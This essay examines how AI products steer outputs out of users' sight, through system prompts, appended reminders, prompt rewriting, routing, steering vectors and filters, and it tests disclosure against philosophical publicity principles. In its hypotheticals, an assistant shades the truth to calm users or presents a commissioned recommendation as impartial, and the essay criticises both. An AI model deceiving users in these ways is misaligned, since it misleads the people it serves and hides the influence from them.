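# Disclosing the hidden steering of AI outputs: does it cost legitimacy or effect?

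## How AI products change requests and answers out of sight

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by computing what is likely to follow the text they have received. The company that trained the model (the provider), and often a second company that has built an app on it (the deployer), add instructions before the user's words, change those words, choose which model receives them and screen the reply. Most users picture a simpler exchange, in which their words go in and the model's words come out. Steering is any such step that shifts outputs in a direction the company has chosen, whether the company acts after the user has asked or sets a standing instruction in advance. Much of it is routine, such as keeping a polite tone or banning weapon recipes, and very little of it is visible to users.

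### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman types "Make a poster for my father's memorial, with the Seattle skyline in watercolour" into a chat app. No single product necessarily puts a request through every step below, but providers have publicly described each one.

Before the user's message, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or deployer that users seldom see. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 of these prompts, most of them from public collections kept by enthusiasts. The system prompt overrides the user's requests, so a rule in it against copyrighted content overrides a request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. It can be long (the nine that Anthropic had released averaged nearly 12,000 characters), and it can change overnight because editing it doesn't require retraining the model. In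 one week of July 2025, xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, adding and removing instructions on political neutrality and content.

The woman could notice how long or cautious the answers were, but she could not tell whether that came from the system prompt, from training or from chance. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute to the model's nature what is really the result of someone's instructions. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of system prompts, raises more serious cases, noting that users often cannot tell whether a company has told the model to withhold information or to put the company's interests ahead of theirs. The main problem is that users don't know what the prompts say, since most of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed knew or suspected that such prompts exist. Only 12% were fully unaware of them, though the group rated its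 own knowledge of AI fairly high.

Next, the AI company may add text to her message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English system prompt that the company posted on 9 November 2026 under an Indonesian title, names six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into types, such as risky and harmless) fires or some other condition is met. One of the six is meant to keep the model to its instructions in long conversations, and Anthropic appends it to the person's message. The prompt also includes a caution about text in tags at the end of a message, since users can add such text themselves and pass it off as Anthropic's. The woman might sense a change of tone late in a long chat, but only Anthropic can know whether a reminder caused it and what the reminder said.

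Her request for a picture usually goes through prompt rewriting, in which a language model alters a request before it reaches the model that will answer it, here an image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the image generator then newly added to ChatGPT, gives two purposes for this. Rewriting adds detail to vague requests, and it enforces policy, for instance by removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide to the same generator on Microsoft's cloud, includes an example much like her request. Six words asking for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. In the chat app, she would see the finished poster and have no way to know which parts of it she had asked for.

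Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, named the silent rewriting of prompts after the shadow ban, in which a social network lets people keep posting but hides their posts from everyone else. Users who are openly refused at least learn that there is a rule. Salvaggio argues that when a company silently rewrites a prompt, users can't discover the model's biases or the constraints the company has used to cover them.

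Mentioning a dead father may affect which model a router chooses to answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had first selected. Users noticed and complained. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. His statement is reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a weblog on language models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users got no notice unless they asked. By October, OpenAI had also changed where it sent these conversations. It explained in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that people who had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model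 would now get GPT-5 Instant, a quicker model, so anyone relying on the first announcement would have expected the wrong one.

Fallback is a type of routing that sends a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model. Providers can tell users when this happens. Fortune (2026) described how Anthropic redirects some cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model and notifies the user. Without a notification, the user may notice a change in style or speed, but only the provider knows what the classifier flagged and how sensitive it was set to be.

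A provider can also change the model's computation instead of editing the text. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the provider adds to the activations. Engineers commonly obtain one by running the model on texts that show some trait and on texts that lack it, then taking the average difference in activations. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues with *h* + α*v* instead of *h*. The number α sets how strongly the model is steered toward the trait, and a negative α steers it away.

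Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) leaves a model's original weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. It trains a small add-on, which the provider can attach for some requests and leave off for others. A common form adds the product of two thin tables to a table of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the thin tables might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The add-on then has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in the original table.

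A user could not detect either method from a single answer. She might notice a dull or evasive reply, but she would blame it on the model. To detect the steering, she would need to compare many answers with those of an unsteered copy, which only the provider has. A company also cannot publish a vector as a readable sentence, because it is a list of thousands of numbers. The company can usefully disclose only what the vector is for and what it did in tests. Both methods, along with prompt modification, were among the unseen limits that Anthropic first announced for its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then replaced those limits with a fallback to another model.

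The last step is a check on the result. Microsoft's service used a content filter to examine the rewritten prompt and, where applicable, the finished image. If the filter blocked a request, the service returned the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI also had a way to replace images. When its classifier judged an image racy, the system resubmitted the prompt with a flag that steered image generation away from such content. Only the provider knows when this has happened, whereas users can see when an image fails to arrive.

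### A typed prompt and its rewrite

Prompt rewriting is the easiest of these steps to detect, because some providers return the rewritten prompt through their application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly. Kayser-Bril used an API in the spring of 2024 for *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, had three image generators produce 8,700 images of German candidates for the European Parliament. One of the DALL·E 3 prompts was about the candidate Hannah Neumann.

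| | Typed prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language | German | English |
| Person | "Hannah Neumann" | "A blonde female politician" |
| Action | "hält eine Rede" (gives a speech) | "is giving a speech" |
| Setting | "vor einer Menschenmenge" (in front of a crowd) | "in front of a crowd of people" |

The rewritten prompt kept the scene but replaced the person's name with an occupation, a sex and a hair colour. The removal of the name follows from the rule about public figures in OpenAI's system card. The card also states that rewriting gives people specific attributes, which explains why a hair colour was added but not why the system chose blonde. Kayser-Bril suspected that the system drew on information from outside the prompt, because a line about another candidate, Alexandra Geese, having dinner with staff became one about an "influential European female politician". A seven-word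 prompt about Martin Häusling became a description of a dinner party with guests of four stated ethnic origins, a kind of rewriting that has caused a separate controversy.

In January 2024 OpenAI had announced that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. In this case, it instead returned a picture of nobody in particular. A user of the regular interface, who never saw the revised prompt, could easily have concluded that the model lacked information about Neumann's appearance.

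The practice continued after Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers from mid-2026, the main language model still revises every image prompt automatically, and the API still returns the revised prompt. In the guide's example, the original prompt describes a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it slightly unclear who has the scarf. The revision puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. Google disclosed less in September 2025, when its API returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. People who wrote longer prompts, and who presumably cared most about the wording, could not see how it had changed.

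### Rewriting as help: the Berkeley experiment

Taking out a politician's name serves the company's policy. Adding detail is supposed to serve the user, and one experiment from the DALL·E 3 period measured whether it did. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a study run under the University of California, Berkeley's ethics review, recruited 2,059 people online in December 2023 and analysed the 1,893 who completed the task properly. (The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, a press account, has 1,891.)

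Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned them, without telling them, to one of three systems: the older DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting by the language model GPT-4, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged the images' similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.

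With rewriting suppressed, DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 by 0.0164 on this scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting on, it won by 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The researchers also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL·E 2 on DALL·E 3 without rewriting, which improved scores by 0.0084. People who had ten tries to adapt to DALL·E 3 did no better with the rewriter on than these old prompts did without it.

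When Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. This happened because the rewriter was built to make pictures richer, while the participants wanted one particular picture. A person with only a vague idea might well have liked the sunset and the mountain, but the experiment did not test that case. Its estimate may also be too low, because GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts in the comparison group despite being told to leave them alone.

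The experiment has a larger gap on the question of disclosure, because none of the participants knew their prompts might be rewritten. A fourth group that could read the revised text might have corrected it on the next try, or switched to phrasings that survived. The 58% loss therefore reflects rewriting that was both ill-matched and hidden, and these data don't show how much of that loss disclosure would have recovered. The result does rule out the argument that hidden help needs no disclosure because it can only do good.

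### Why training is a separate matter

Training shapes answers at least as much as the steps described so far, which are separate from it. OpenAI describes the two separately in the DALL·E 3 card. Before training, the company filtered the most explicit pictures out of the data, and it loosened its broader filters after finding that they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. The refusals, blocklists, rewriting and output checks came afterwards and operate while the product runs.

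The distinction between steering a model in training and steering it at run time matters because it determines what a company can disclose. It has no moral weight of its own, since a company can tilt a model as far through its training data as through a prompt. But the choice of training data affects every picture a little. The company doesn't intervene at any one moment, and there is no unaltered version of the output, so the company can do little more than describe its choice in general terms. Steering at run time affects a particular message at a particular moment, so the provider can log it and report it to the user.

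Disclosures of run-time steering also go out of date faster than disclosures of training. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on overseeing run-time instructions, notes that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active at a given time. An undated disclosure is therefore little help in explaining last month's answer. PEFT combines training and run-time steering, because the provider trains the add-on beforehand and attaches it while the product runs. If the provider attaches it only to certain requests, it can report when it did so, as with any other run-time steering.

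### Nudges, defaults and three forms of disclosure

Most experiments on whether influence survives disclosure come from research on nudges and defaults, not AI. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, listing trains above flights in a travel assistant is a nudge. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Google's rewriter is a default for developers because they can turn it off by changing one setting, whereas nobody could turn off Microsoft's rewriting for DALL·E 3, so it was not a default. The rewriting of the memorial poster request is not a nudge, because it changes what the woman asked for without presenting her with a choice. Steering is much closer to nudging when the product gives advice and the user still has to decide.

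Companies have disclosed steering in three forms. One is general notice, a public statement that a kind of steering exists, which doesn't include the text used or identify when the steering occurs. Examples are OpenAI's 2023 account of prompt rewriting and Anthropic's list of reminders, which gives their names but not their wording.

Published text means the exact wording of an instruction or rule. Anthropic publishes more of it than most companies. However, it states in *System prompts* that for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that a Claude model described rules for ending abusive conversations that were not in the published prompt. The model attributed them to extra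 blocks for particular features. A model's report of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgment that it leaves some prompt text unpublished.

Notice at the time is a message to the user that steering has affected this particular answer, such as a fallback notification. The revised prompt in an API response gives developers the same notice, but users see it only if the developer passes it on. ChatGPT will name its model when asked, but this is not notice, because the user must already suspect something to ask. A published rule can also restrict what a notice includes. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an instruction that when the model declines a request for child safety reasons, it should state the principle but not the cues that triggered the refusal.

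The woman with the poster would learn from a general notice that requests like hers may pass through a rewriter. If the text of the rule were published, she could read it and object to it. She would learn that the rewriter had added the mountain only if she were notified at the time.

Whether a company may steer in a given way is a separate question from whether the steering still works once people know about it. The first calls for reasons the company could openly give to the people affected, while the second calls for experiments. A shopping assistant set to favour the house brand might keep selling it after full disclosure, but those sales would not make the practice fair. A filter against dangerous requests might be entirely defensible and still become less effective once disclosed. Even Salvaggio, who opposes hidden rewriting, grants that people who do not know about it cannot adjust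 their prompts to get around it.

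## The publicity test and how to run it

The publicity test comes from political philosophy and can be used to judge whether a company may steer its product in a particular way. A policy passes if its makers could openly state and defend it to the people it affects. The test began in the eighteenth century as a condition on how states behave, and since 2008 a looser form has served as a guideline for nudges. The versions differ in what they cover and how much they demand, so passing may show a good deal or almost nothing, depending on the version used.

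### Kant's test and its limits

Immanuel Kant set out the test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to Kant, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the general rule a person acts on, including its purpose, such as "I will break a treaty whenever my state's survival depends on it". One runs the test by imagining the maxim announced to everyone it concerns and working out what they would do. The maxim fails if the announcement would defeat its purpose or would inevitably rouse everyone against it. Kant thought that only a maxim's injustice could explain universal resistance that one can predict without knowing any particulars.

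He took his examples from politics and diplomacy. If a large state announced that it intended to annex any small neighbour whose land cut its territory in two, the small states would unite early, or rival powers would come to fight over the same land, and the plan would fail. A company might have a similar policy: "When customers ask our assistant for the best product, it will name the one we earn most on and present the choice as impartial." Customers who read that policy would stop asking the assistant for recommendations.

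A maxim that passes the publicity test may still be unjust because, as Kant noted, people with decidedly superior power have no need to hide their plans. In his example, a ruler whom nobody can resist loses nothing by announcing that he will execute the leaders of every rebellion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the stronger the despot, the more maxims pass the test. An AI company with a captive market has a milder form of this power. It could announce that its assistant favours its own products and lose hardly any customers, but this would show only that they have few alternatives.

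Failing the test also proves less than Kant thought. If the police announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafiosi will hide and the raid will be useless, but nobody concludes that the raid is unjust. The philosopher David Luban proposed a fix that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sound: self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if whatever defeats the maxim rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The small states' reaction counts against the large state's plan because they unite in self-defence, but the mafiosi hide to avoid arrest, so their reaction doesn't count against the raid. Similarly, a shopper who leaves after learning about the commission gives evidence against the steering, but someone who rewords a request for a bomb recipe after reading the filter's rules gives no evidence against the filter.

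Kant wanted a criterion that anyone could apply easily, but Luban's repaired version works only for someone who already has a view about whose resistance is justified. It is still useful because it replaces the question "would this survive disclosure?" with "who would resist, and would they be right to?", which people can discuss with evidence.

Kant also offered a positive companion principle, that maxims which *need* publicity to achieve their end agree with right. Steering that works only in the open, such as a label on sponsored answers, seems to meet this condition, but that isn't enough to justify it, because threats need publicity too. The ruler's threat to execute rebels deters only people who have heard it.

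### Imagined publicity and real publicity

Kant's test is hypothetical, so a policymaker can run it without telling anyone. Because the policymaker imagines an ideal, rational public, neither uproar nor indifference from the real public proves whether a policy passes. Actual publicity means telling people about the policy. Company executives who say they would be comfortable if a practice came out are claiming to pass the hypothetical test, but saying so leaves their users no better informed about it.

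People who test their own policies with a thought experiment tend to decide that the policies pass. Luban therefore argued that the best way to get policies that *could* withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they *will* face it. John Stuart Mill made a similar case for open voting in 1861, arguing that people who must account for their conduct have to decide beforehand how they would defend it. The political theorist Jon Elster added that speakers in front of an audience have to speak in terms of reasons instead of interests, and may end up believing the reasons.

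The evidence for this effect is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Naurin's finding that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private, the reverse of what Elster's theory predicts. It also cites Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who found that central bank advisers became less willing to voice disagreement when their deliberations were public. But these findings are about publishing discussions, while the publicity test is about rules. A company can publish how it steers its model without publishing its staff's internal debates about it.

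### Sidgwick's case for a secret morality

Henry Sidgwick defended nearly the opposite of Kant's principle in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce overall, and he noticed that some acts do good only while they are rare. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, for example, but society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. But if people generally agreed that useful lies were legitimate, the feeling against lying that keeps lies rare would fade. A utilitarian might therefore be right to tell a certain lie only as long as few people knew that such lies were permissible. Sidgwick also held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

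A product team could reach the same conclusion without having read Sidgwick. Suppose it decides that its assistant should shade the truth slightly to calm frightened users. If the team disclosed this, users would doubt the assistant's other answers, even the accurate ones. So the team keeps quiet about the rule, and about having rules of that kind. This case is harder than the hidden commission because the team isn't acting out of greed and disclosure would do real harm.

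Luban replies that secrecy is justified only if the people keeping the secret are less ignorant or wrong-headed than the public, and that to show this, one must look at how they got their positions. AI companies hire people to build and sell products, which is weak evidence that those people know better than users what users should believe. Luban's chapter *The Publicity Principle* (1996) traces the demand for publicity to the Enlightenment faith that ordinary citizens can think about politics without guidance from above. Someone who rejects that faith will find Sidgwick more persuasive.

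A defender of Sidgwick can also say that the publicity requirement begs the question, because a moral theory might be true even if announcing it did harm, just as a medical fact can be true and upsetting. This is a fair objection to making publicity a condition on true moral theories, but it helps the product team much less. Even a true theory would not give the team authority over people who don't know that anyone is exercising it. Secrecy also makes mistakes in a rule harder to correct, since nobody outside the team can point them out.

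### From Rawls's institutions to single policies

The modern version of the publicity condition comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls applied it specifically to principles of justice for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He wanted everyone to know those principles, to know that everyone else knows them, and so on.

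The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides publicity into three requirements. The principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance of them to succeed. They must tell people clearly enough what to do, using information people can get. And people must be able to verify that others comply, at least in the aggregate. For example, we can tell whether people generally refrain from littering without watching each of them. Aggregate checks also suit AI, where a large sample of answers may show whether a company keeps to the rule it has announced.

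The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Rawls's followers demanded too much precision from public rules. In wartime Britain, justice required everyone to "do his bit", and a good-faith effort was enough even though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Defenders of public rules can answer that precision matters more as the burdens on those who follow a rule grow relative to the benefits. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008), doubts that Rawls held so strict a constraint. For steering, it seems sensible to let an instruction to be fair to both sides of a political dispute stay somewhat vague, but to make a rule on when to withhold medical information from a patient more precise.

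Rawls's separate doctrine of public reason concerns the justifications people owe one another. It holds that those who exercise political power should appeal only to reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or idea of a good life. A standard objection is that this encourages people to get their way with arguments they don't believe. The same risk arises when a company justifies a commercially convenient restriction as a safety measure.

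In *Nudge* (2008), the book that made nudging popular with governments, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopted Rawls's publicity principle but changed it considerably. In their version, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) recounts their two reasons. A government that adopts such a policy risks embarrassment when the policy comes out, and it fails to respect its citizens by treating them as tools. Thaler and Sunstein recommended the principle to private organisations as well.

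Rawls applied publicity to the principles behind a society's institutions and required those principles to be common knowledge. Thaler and Sunstein extend it to details as small as the layout of a form, but they require only that a nudge be defensible if somebody asks. A company could therefore meet their standard with a press statement it never releases.

Hansen and Jespersen argue that meeting this standard isn't enough to make an influence acceptable. They observe that a paternalistic government could meet it, since it may be willing to defend pushing people around for their own good. Their most telling case is subliminal advertising, an example Thaler and Sunstein raised themselves. It influences people through messages they don't consciously notice. Thaler and Sunstein reject it even when the advertiser announces it in advance, because people cannot see the influence and so cannot monitor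 it.

That verdict commits them to a second, stricter standard of visibility, and Hansen and Jespersen show that it would condemn nudges they approve of. Painted stripes on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive make drivers feel that they are speeding up before a dangerous curve, and drivers don't see how the effect works. Smaller cafeteria plates reduce how much people eat in much the same unnoticed way. Since Thaler and Sunstein also insist that no design is neutral, a cafeteria manager who learns about plate sizes is stuck. Ignoring the effect neglects the diners' health, and using it breaks the rule. (Hansen and Jespersen's own proposal turns on whether people can work out a nudge's aim and means as it happens.)

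The dilemma is less strict for software than for dishes, because a chat app can show the rewritten prompt beside the typed one. But the subliminal case still applies in full. A company can announce an excellent aim and still use a method that the people it steers could reasonably refuse, so a defence of steering has to justify both the aim and the method.

### Keeping the details secret and the policy public

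Some policies are defensible only if part of them stays hidden. For example, a city might inspect restaurant kitchens without warning. It would publish the policy, the hygiene standards and the penalties, but keep the dates secret, because a restaurant that knew the date could clean up just for that day. Announcing that a kitchen will be inspected on 4 March would defeat the purpose of the inspection, but the city can safely announce that it inspects every kitchen at undisclosed times, and this policy probably works better when restaurants know about it.

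This is second-order publicity, in which a particular act stays secret while those responsible for it openly state and defend the policy of secrecy. Luban's account explains why this is possible. Publicity is more likely to defeat a specific maxim than a general one, so a maxim that fails in its detailed form may pass in a more general one. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* attributes the formula "second order publicity about first order secrecy" to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson and Amy Gutmann stated the conditions more fully in a passage that Sagar (2007) quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

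An AI provider could follow the same pattern. It might announce that it screens requests for help with weapons, that it will not reveal which signs trigger the screen, and that it will later publish how often the screen stopped harmless requests.

Anyone can make a rule pass the publicity test by stating it generally enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an imaginary court system whose real goal is peace, and which keeps the peace best if people believe its goal is justice. The rule "Let people think we pursue justice when that best secures peace" defeats itself once published. A more general version, "Let people think we pursue one legitimate goal when that best serves another", permits the same deception and can be published without defeating itself. Kant did not specify how general the rule should be, so the test can forbid too much or too little.

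AI companies also use very general maxims, such as "We may adjust responses to improve your experience," which covers both adding a sunset to a picture and hiding a competitor's product. A practical standard is to state the rule in enough detail that people who would object to the hidden part can do so after reading it. Restaurant owners can argue against surprise inspections without knowing the dates, but a shopper who reads only about an improved experience doesn't know enough to object to a competitor's product being hidden.

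Sagar raises a deeper problem about who decides whether the secrecy is necessary. Nobody can weigh the harm of disclosing a secret without knowing it, so in practice the officials who keep the secret decide. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. He also doubts that demanding reasons will help much, because officials can answer in very general terms or argue that the reasons are themselves sensitive. As an example, he noted in 2007 that the United States government had for half a century refused requests for even the most general information about its intelligence budget.

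Sometimes the reasons are sensitive. An American agency may give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, because admitting its existence would reveal what it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers even this compatible with publicity if the public has debated the permissible grounds for such replies and procedural checks exist. In *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, Stirnimann proposes a minimum check by at least one other person who has no ties to the authority concealing the information.

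Independent review is an improvement, but Sagar warns that the executive's day-to-day control of the security apparatus remains an obstacle to it. He concludes that democracies depend on leaks, and so on the character of the people who leak. AI companies are in a similar situation, since Neumann and colleagues found most of their system prompts in collections kept by enthusiasts. A reviewer who can draw a sample from a company's logs is much more useful than one who reads whatever the company selects.

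### Acceptance that the steering itself produced

Suppose a company does everything openly, and surveys find that its users approve. Their approval is perceived legitimacy, meaning that they accept the influence as rightful. It is some evidence that the influence is justified, but how strong that evidence is depends on what led them to approve.

In *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory* (2005), Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count in that power's favour if the power itself produced the acceptance. A regime cannot cite its citizens' loyalty if its own censors created that loyalty. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams described a test for such beliefs, which is to ask whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had acquired it.

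An assistant that many people use to read about technology companies might have a standing instruction to describe its maker's steering as routine and harmless. If its users then reported that steering didn't bother them, the company could not use that result in its defence, because the steering may well have produced it. Sagar makes a related point about public opinion as a check on government. He writes that people need not form independent opinions, but they must be able to, so that they don't have to rely on the body they are judging.

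Williams's test has limits here because he was writing about coercive power, and a chatbot doesn't coerce anyone. Every belief also has causes, many of them institutional. State schools teach children to value democracy, and that alone is no reason to discount what they believe as adults. The test discounts only the beliefs that people would abandon if they understood the causes, and nobody can directly observe which beliefs those are. A rough substitute is to check whether people who learned about the practice from another source approve of it as readily as the product's users do.

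### Does a private company owe anyone a justification?

Kant and Rawls were writing about political power. A company might reply that it is not a government, and that its users agreed to its terms and may leave whenever they like. Citizens cannot opt out of their state's laws in that way, and a state can imprison them. Newspapers choose an editorial line and shops arrange their shelves without defending each choice to the public. Rawls's publicity condition governs a society's basic institutions, and extending it to the conduct of each firm requires a further argument. Even freedom of information laws, which exist to open up governments, commonly protect trade secrets. Letting companies build assistants with different characters also has some value, and they might be slower to do so if they had to justify every choice to everyone.

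These are good arguments, but the appeal to free exit doesn't cover hidden steering, because people cannot leave over a practice they don't know about. Hansen and Jespersen similarly argue that people's freedom in principle to choose otherwise is not much of a defence of nudges that work without their active consent and knowledge. So even on the purely contractual view, a company has to disclose any steering that would matter to someone deciding whether to use the product, though it doesn't have to justify it. A statement such as "Our assistant favours our own brand, and you are free to shop elsewhere" would be enough.

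To argue that companies must justify their steering as well as disclose it, one has to show that their power resembles a state's in some relevant respect. One possible resemblance is scale. If a handful of companies supply most assistants and all steer in the same direction, a user who leaves one will meet the same steering at the next. Dependence also matters, since a person whose work and records are inside a product will find it hard to leave, and an employer may have chosen the product in the first place. Steering that affects public opinion also reaches people who never agreed to any terms, such as a voter who reads a slanted summary on a friend's phone.

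Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, derives duties of transparency from the democratic ideals of representation, liberty and equality. He holds that these duties bind "public and private actors alike", but that they are qualified and that the same ideals sometimes permit concealment.

A company is not a state, and its duty to defend its instructions publicly more plausibly grows with its power. Two people who run a chatbot that talks like a pirate owe their users a label at most, and it would be absurd to demand a public defence of every instruction they write. A company whose assistant answers political questions for a large share of an electorate owes reasons that people of opposed political views could accept, together with some outside review. The weakness of this position is that nobody has agreed on a threshold, and companies in the middle will place themselves at the lenient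 end. Legislators could settle the matter instead, since they do owe the public a justification for what they allow companies to do, but they would still need disclosure first because they cannot regulate a practice they have never heard of.

### Five questions to put to an act of steering

The questions below apply the test to a single act of steering. The running example is a shopping assistant that its owner has set to favour the house brand. The order of the questions matters because the later ones depend on the sentence written in answer to question 1.

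1. Can you state the rule so that the people it affects would recognise what it does to them? Include what triggers it, which way it pushes and why. "When two products suit the shopper about equally, the assistant recommends ours, because we earn more on it" is a proper answer. "We personalise your results" fails. So does a sentence that leaves out the purpose that actually decided the matter, or a rule that nobody at the company is able to write down.

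2. What would people do if they read that sentence, and would they be right to do it? The steering fails if publication would defeat it because people have good grounds to resist, as shoppers do when they have taken the recommendation for an impartial one. It does not fail merely because the people it properly guards against would try to get round it. If the rule would survive only because users have nowhere else to go, don't count that in its favour.

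3. Could you defend both the aim and the method to the people who lose by them? A small shop can perhaps say that it is a shop and prefers to sell its own goods. A company on which much of the public relies needs reasons that people could accept without sharing its commercial interests or its politics. The defence fails if it requires a falsehood, or if it justifies the aim and has nothing to offer for the method. Announced subliminal advertising for vegetables would fail in the second way.

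4. What remains secret, do people know that something does, and who outside the company can check it? The owner of the shopping assistant might reasonably withhold the exact formula that ranks products, which sellers could exploit. It fails if it hides the existence of the formula, if it withholds more than it needs to for the rule to work, or if the company alone decides what it needs to withhold.

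5. Would people still accept the steering if they understood how they came to accept it? Look at where the evidence of acceptance comes from. It fails if the satisfied shoppers learned what they know about the ranking from the assistant itself, and shoppers who learned about it elsewhere object.

The remedy depends on which question the company fails. If it fails question 1, it has to write a better sentence and start again, because there is nothing yet to judge. Failing question 2 or 3 is a reason to change or drop the steering, because disclosure doesn't fix a rule that people are right to resist. A company that fails question 4 can often fix the problem by admitting what it withholds and bringing in a reviewer. One that fails question 5 has lost its evidence of consent, and must either collect better evidence or rely on the reasons it gave in answer to question 3.

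## How much a person must be able to see

A company can publish a rule in full and still leave people unable to tell when it has been applied. Suppose a shopper has read that an assistant recommends the house brand whenever two products suit her about equally. If she asks for a kettle and the assistant recommends the house brand, she can't tell whether that kettle suited her best or only about as well as another.

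### Announcing an influence and being able to spot it

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished two kinds of openness. A government offers type transparency when it announces that it will use a certain kind of influence, and token transparency when people can recognise each particular use. A shopper may know that a kind of influence is being used without recognising it in a particular case.

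Bovens's main example builds on subliminal advertising, which Thaler and Sunstein reject even when the advertiser announces it. A government fighting obesity splices images of happy people eating carrots into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. The images are too brief for anyone to notice. If the government announces the campaign, viewers know what type of influence it is using, but they still can't notice the individual images. They can only hope that it won't also splice in advertisements for itself before the next election. Diners in a cafeteria that puts salad first to encourage healthy eating can at least see where the salad is.

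The cafeteria could go further and put up a billboard explaining the arrangement. But Bovens conjectured, without running experiments, that such techniques "work best in the dark", so that the more a nudger reveals about each use, the less effect it has. His reason was that nudges rely on features of a choice that people wouldn't accept as reasons for it. Nobody believes that a dish is better because it comes first. He also cites car buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, they try to be consistent. Some do so by deciding that the radio would be worth the money the next day too, so even this example doesn't show whether knowing about the effect makes people less likely to buy the radio.

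Bovens expected full disclosure to weaken nudges, so he required only that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge and work out the intention behind it. He didn't think it was enough for experts with special equipment to be able to do this. A majority may vote for a government that nudges, and he wanted the minority who object to be able to unmask the nudges for themselves.

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, made the standard more precise by requiring that people be able to detect nudges with no more than reasonable effort. They should be able to find out which types of nudge are in use and infer from this when they are being nudged. Few car buyers can list the safety rules that shaped their car, but they can look them up. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, add that a notice for every nudge would be absurd, since people aren't notified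 each time a law applies to them either.

Hidden steering of an AI usually fails even this modest standard. A diner can walk along the counter, but even a watchful chat user sees only one answer and has no unsteered version to compare it with. She is closer to the television viewer, unless the company supplies what she can't see. The company can't use Schmidt's comparison with car safety as an excuse, because he was defending governments whose rules citizens can look up and contest. He thinks public policy should contain the power of private companies to nudge people opaquely.

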